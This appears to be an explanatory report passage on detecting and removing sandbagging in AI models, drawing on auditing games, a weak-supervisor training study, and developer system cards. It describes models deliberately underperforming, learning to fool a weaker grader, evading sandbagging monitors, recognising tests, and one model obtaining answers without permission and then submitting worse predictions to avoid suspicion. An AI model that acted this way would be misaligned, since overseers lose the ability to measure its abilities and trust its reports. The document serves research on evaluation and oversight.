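Detecting sandbagging requires an auditor to explain why each model improved, whereas removing it only requires bringing every model up to its full performance, and it does no harm if an honest model improves too. A gain of 10 points, like Baobab's, is as large as the smallest gap that the game's rules counted as sandbagging, so its size alone doesn't show whether the model was sandbagging. The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding, since Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password.

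Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards to any model that scores at least 50% on a hacking test. A new model scores 31%, then 58% after training on one demonstration. The developer should add the safeguards whether or not the model was sandbagging, because it is evidently close to being able to do the tasks. To accuse the model of sandbagging, an auditor would need to know how much models that aren't sandbagging gain from the same training. If three comparable models of that kind gained 4, 9 and 22 points, the new model's 27-point gain would be a reason to investigate further but not proof.

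Detection still matters because, as AISI points out in its project summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways that restoring its test score would not reveal. Training also requires access that outside testers do not always have, and perfect demonstrations are hard to write for open-ended work such as research.

Training a model on demonstrations from one test does not reliably raise its score on another. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on reasoning or programming demonstrations did not improve its hacking score. An evaluator therefore needs a demonstration for each test that matters.

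Two other techniques did worse. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests did not raise the scores of either sandbagging model. Adding random noise to their weights sometimes raised scores. The best score with noise averaged 9% above the normal score on tests where the model was sandbagging and 4% above it on tests where it was not. That difference is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

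The game involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial, so it cannot give a detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the main game also came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to elicit than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. The password-trained model may also be harder to detect, because it does not need to reason about whether and how to underperform, which leaves no such reasoning for an auditor to find.

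### Training with a weaker supervisor

The blue team had a stronger model to supply correct answers, but there may be no stronger model than the most capable ones. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a 2026 study of this problem by Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic.

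The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to give plausible but wrong answers when its system prompt told it to, and it did so in up to 90% of cases. A second team tried to recover the model's real ability in mathematics, science and programming, using ten verified answers and a weaker model as supervisor, either GPT-4o mini or the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The team used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the supervisor's scores determine which ones the training encourages.

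| Training | Share of capability recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 40% in mathematics |
| Imitating the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Little or none in nearly every run |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1 8B |

With the weakest supervisor, imitation alone recovered less than half of the model's ability in mathematics, presumably because the model copied the supervisor's mistakes. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor, so its reward rose while its accuracy did not. Since a rising training score can look like successful elicitation, auditors need to measure accuracy on separate questions with known answers.

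Combining imitation with reinforcement learning worked because imitation broke the model's habit of giving wrong answers, so it produced some correct ones that reinforcement learning could encourage. Ten verified answers did nearly as well in the best cases, so when checking answers is expensive, it may be worth paying experts for a few reliable ones.

These results depend on the model being unable to distinguish training from deployment. When the researchers gave it cues to tell them apart, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. An evaluator who trains a model before testing it therefore has to train it with the same system settings, prompt format and background information as in real use. The final test should also look like deployment, because a high score in the training setting does not show that the improvement carries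 over.

The sandbagging in this study was also artificial, and the tasks were short. In a long programming or research project, a model would have more opportunities to underperform, and an auditor would find it harder to identify the step that went wrong.

### What developers report

Developers publish some of their own checks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: all 403 from the final model's tests outside biology, and a random 597 from biology tests of a version trained not to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and separately for anything else of concern. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that exceeded a low threshold on either score.

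Most had explanations other than sandbagging. In four, the model had found a way to cheat and chose a lower-scoring honest answer. In five, it submitted a good answer and only then declared that it was refusing the task. (The categories that Anthropic lists add up to 21, not 20.)

Anthropic classed one case as possible sandbagging. The model had obtained the answers to a prediction task without permission. It considered submitting near-perfect predictions but submitted less accurate ones, reasoning that a perfect result might look suspicious. Anthropic does not consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to appear less capable. Anthropic still found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

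The review can find sandbagging that leaves signs in the text, but in the auditing game, people and AI tools read Cedar's transcripts and found no such signs. Anthropic does not describe any human check of the roughly 980 transcripts that its grader passed. An auditor could sample this excluded pool. If a researcher read 100 of them at random and found no visible sandbagging, up to about 29 of the 980 could still contain some. Even reading all 980 would not reveal an ability that the model never showed.

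Elicitation could reveal sandbagging, but Anthropic did not use every method available. It trained a version of the model not to refuse, which deals with open refusals. In its separate tests of covert behaviour, it did not fine-tune the model on the specific tasks, and it lists this as one reason for limited confidence because some risk of sandbagging remains. Fine-tuning of that kind worked best in the auditing game.

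OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on evaluations, it did so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. OpenAI adds that it is hard to tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability when a monitor sees only a model's actions. The news outlet Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

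This shows what Astra can do when instructed, but it doesn't establish what Astra does by default. OpenAI reports that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in a test that did not prompt it to. However, if monitors miss sandbagging when researchers know it is there, finding none in other tests is weak evidence that it is absent. According to Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra already underperforms on safety-related tasks it doesn't like.

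Open refusals are easier to handle than deliberate wrong answers. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes to calculate a cautious upper limit on performance. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15, its score is 60% before this adjustment and 75% after. The adjusted score is an upper limit only if all 25 wrong answers were honest mistakes. The adjustment can also exaggerate progress, and the commentary attributes a few of the large increases in Astra's scores to it. Reporting both scores lets readers see how much of an increase comes from refusals.

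### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In results included in OpenAI's card, the research organisation Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the very high setting. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in this short series of tests were not substantial evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

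Models do not always write down their suspicion that they are being tested, so a count of written mentions is best treated as a minimum. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as significant, and notes that the model does not always put them into words. For the earlier Mythos Preview, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* quotes an Anthropic estimate, based on the model's internal activity, that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

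Asking a model about sandbagging can reveal that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Mythos Preview voiced clear suspicion mainly in extreme scenarios or when the prompt indicated a test, for example by telling the model it was undergoing a sandbagging assessment.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is not evidence of sandbagging. The model might simply try harder, and its score would then overstate how well it performs in ordinary use. The effect may also be small. Anthropic found that hints of awareness and reasoning about grading seemed to have only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. But if a model recognises a test and scores poorly, the evaluator cannot assume that it would do equally poorly in real use. Capability tests are especially prone to this problem because a multiple-choice question with a required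 answer format looks like an exam however carefully it is written.

OpenAI checked for test awareness in two ways when it simulated its employees' coding work. Researchers restored more than 54,000 past tasks and had Astra complete the next step with simulated tools. They asked another model to pick the real continuation from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The researchers also compared Astra with its predecessor after excluding tasks in which either model had voiced awareness of a test. Astra had 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour on the remaining tasks, compared with 53% fewer overall, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness might.

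The simulation was realistic but imperfect. Astra voiced awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mixture of models that did the original work. Part of that difference may come from the models rather than the simulation, since Astra's predecessor voiced awareness in only 2.8% of the same tasks.

Evaluation awareness also weakens the conclusions an auditor can draw from planted items. If a system surfaces all 15 planted alerts, the upper limit on its withholding rate is 18%, as calculated earlier. If the system recognises a share r of planted alerts as tests and surfaces all of those, the auditor has to divide that limit by 1 − r. A system that recognises half the planted alerts could therefore be withholding up to 36% of the real ones.

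If the system recognises nine in ten planted alerts, the test of 15 cannot rule out any rate of withholding, because even a system that withheld every alert it believed to be real would have a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of passing. The auditor would need about 164 planted alerts, all surfaced, to restore the original limit of 18%. The share the system recognises, r, is unknown, and counting its written suspicions gives only a lower bound. Making the planted alerts harder to recognise is therefore usually a better use of effort than planting more of them.
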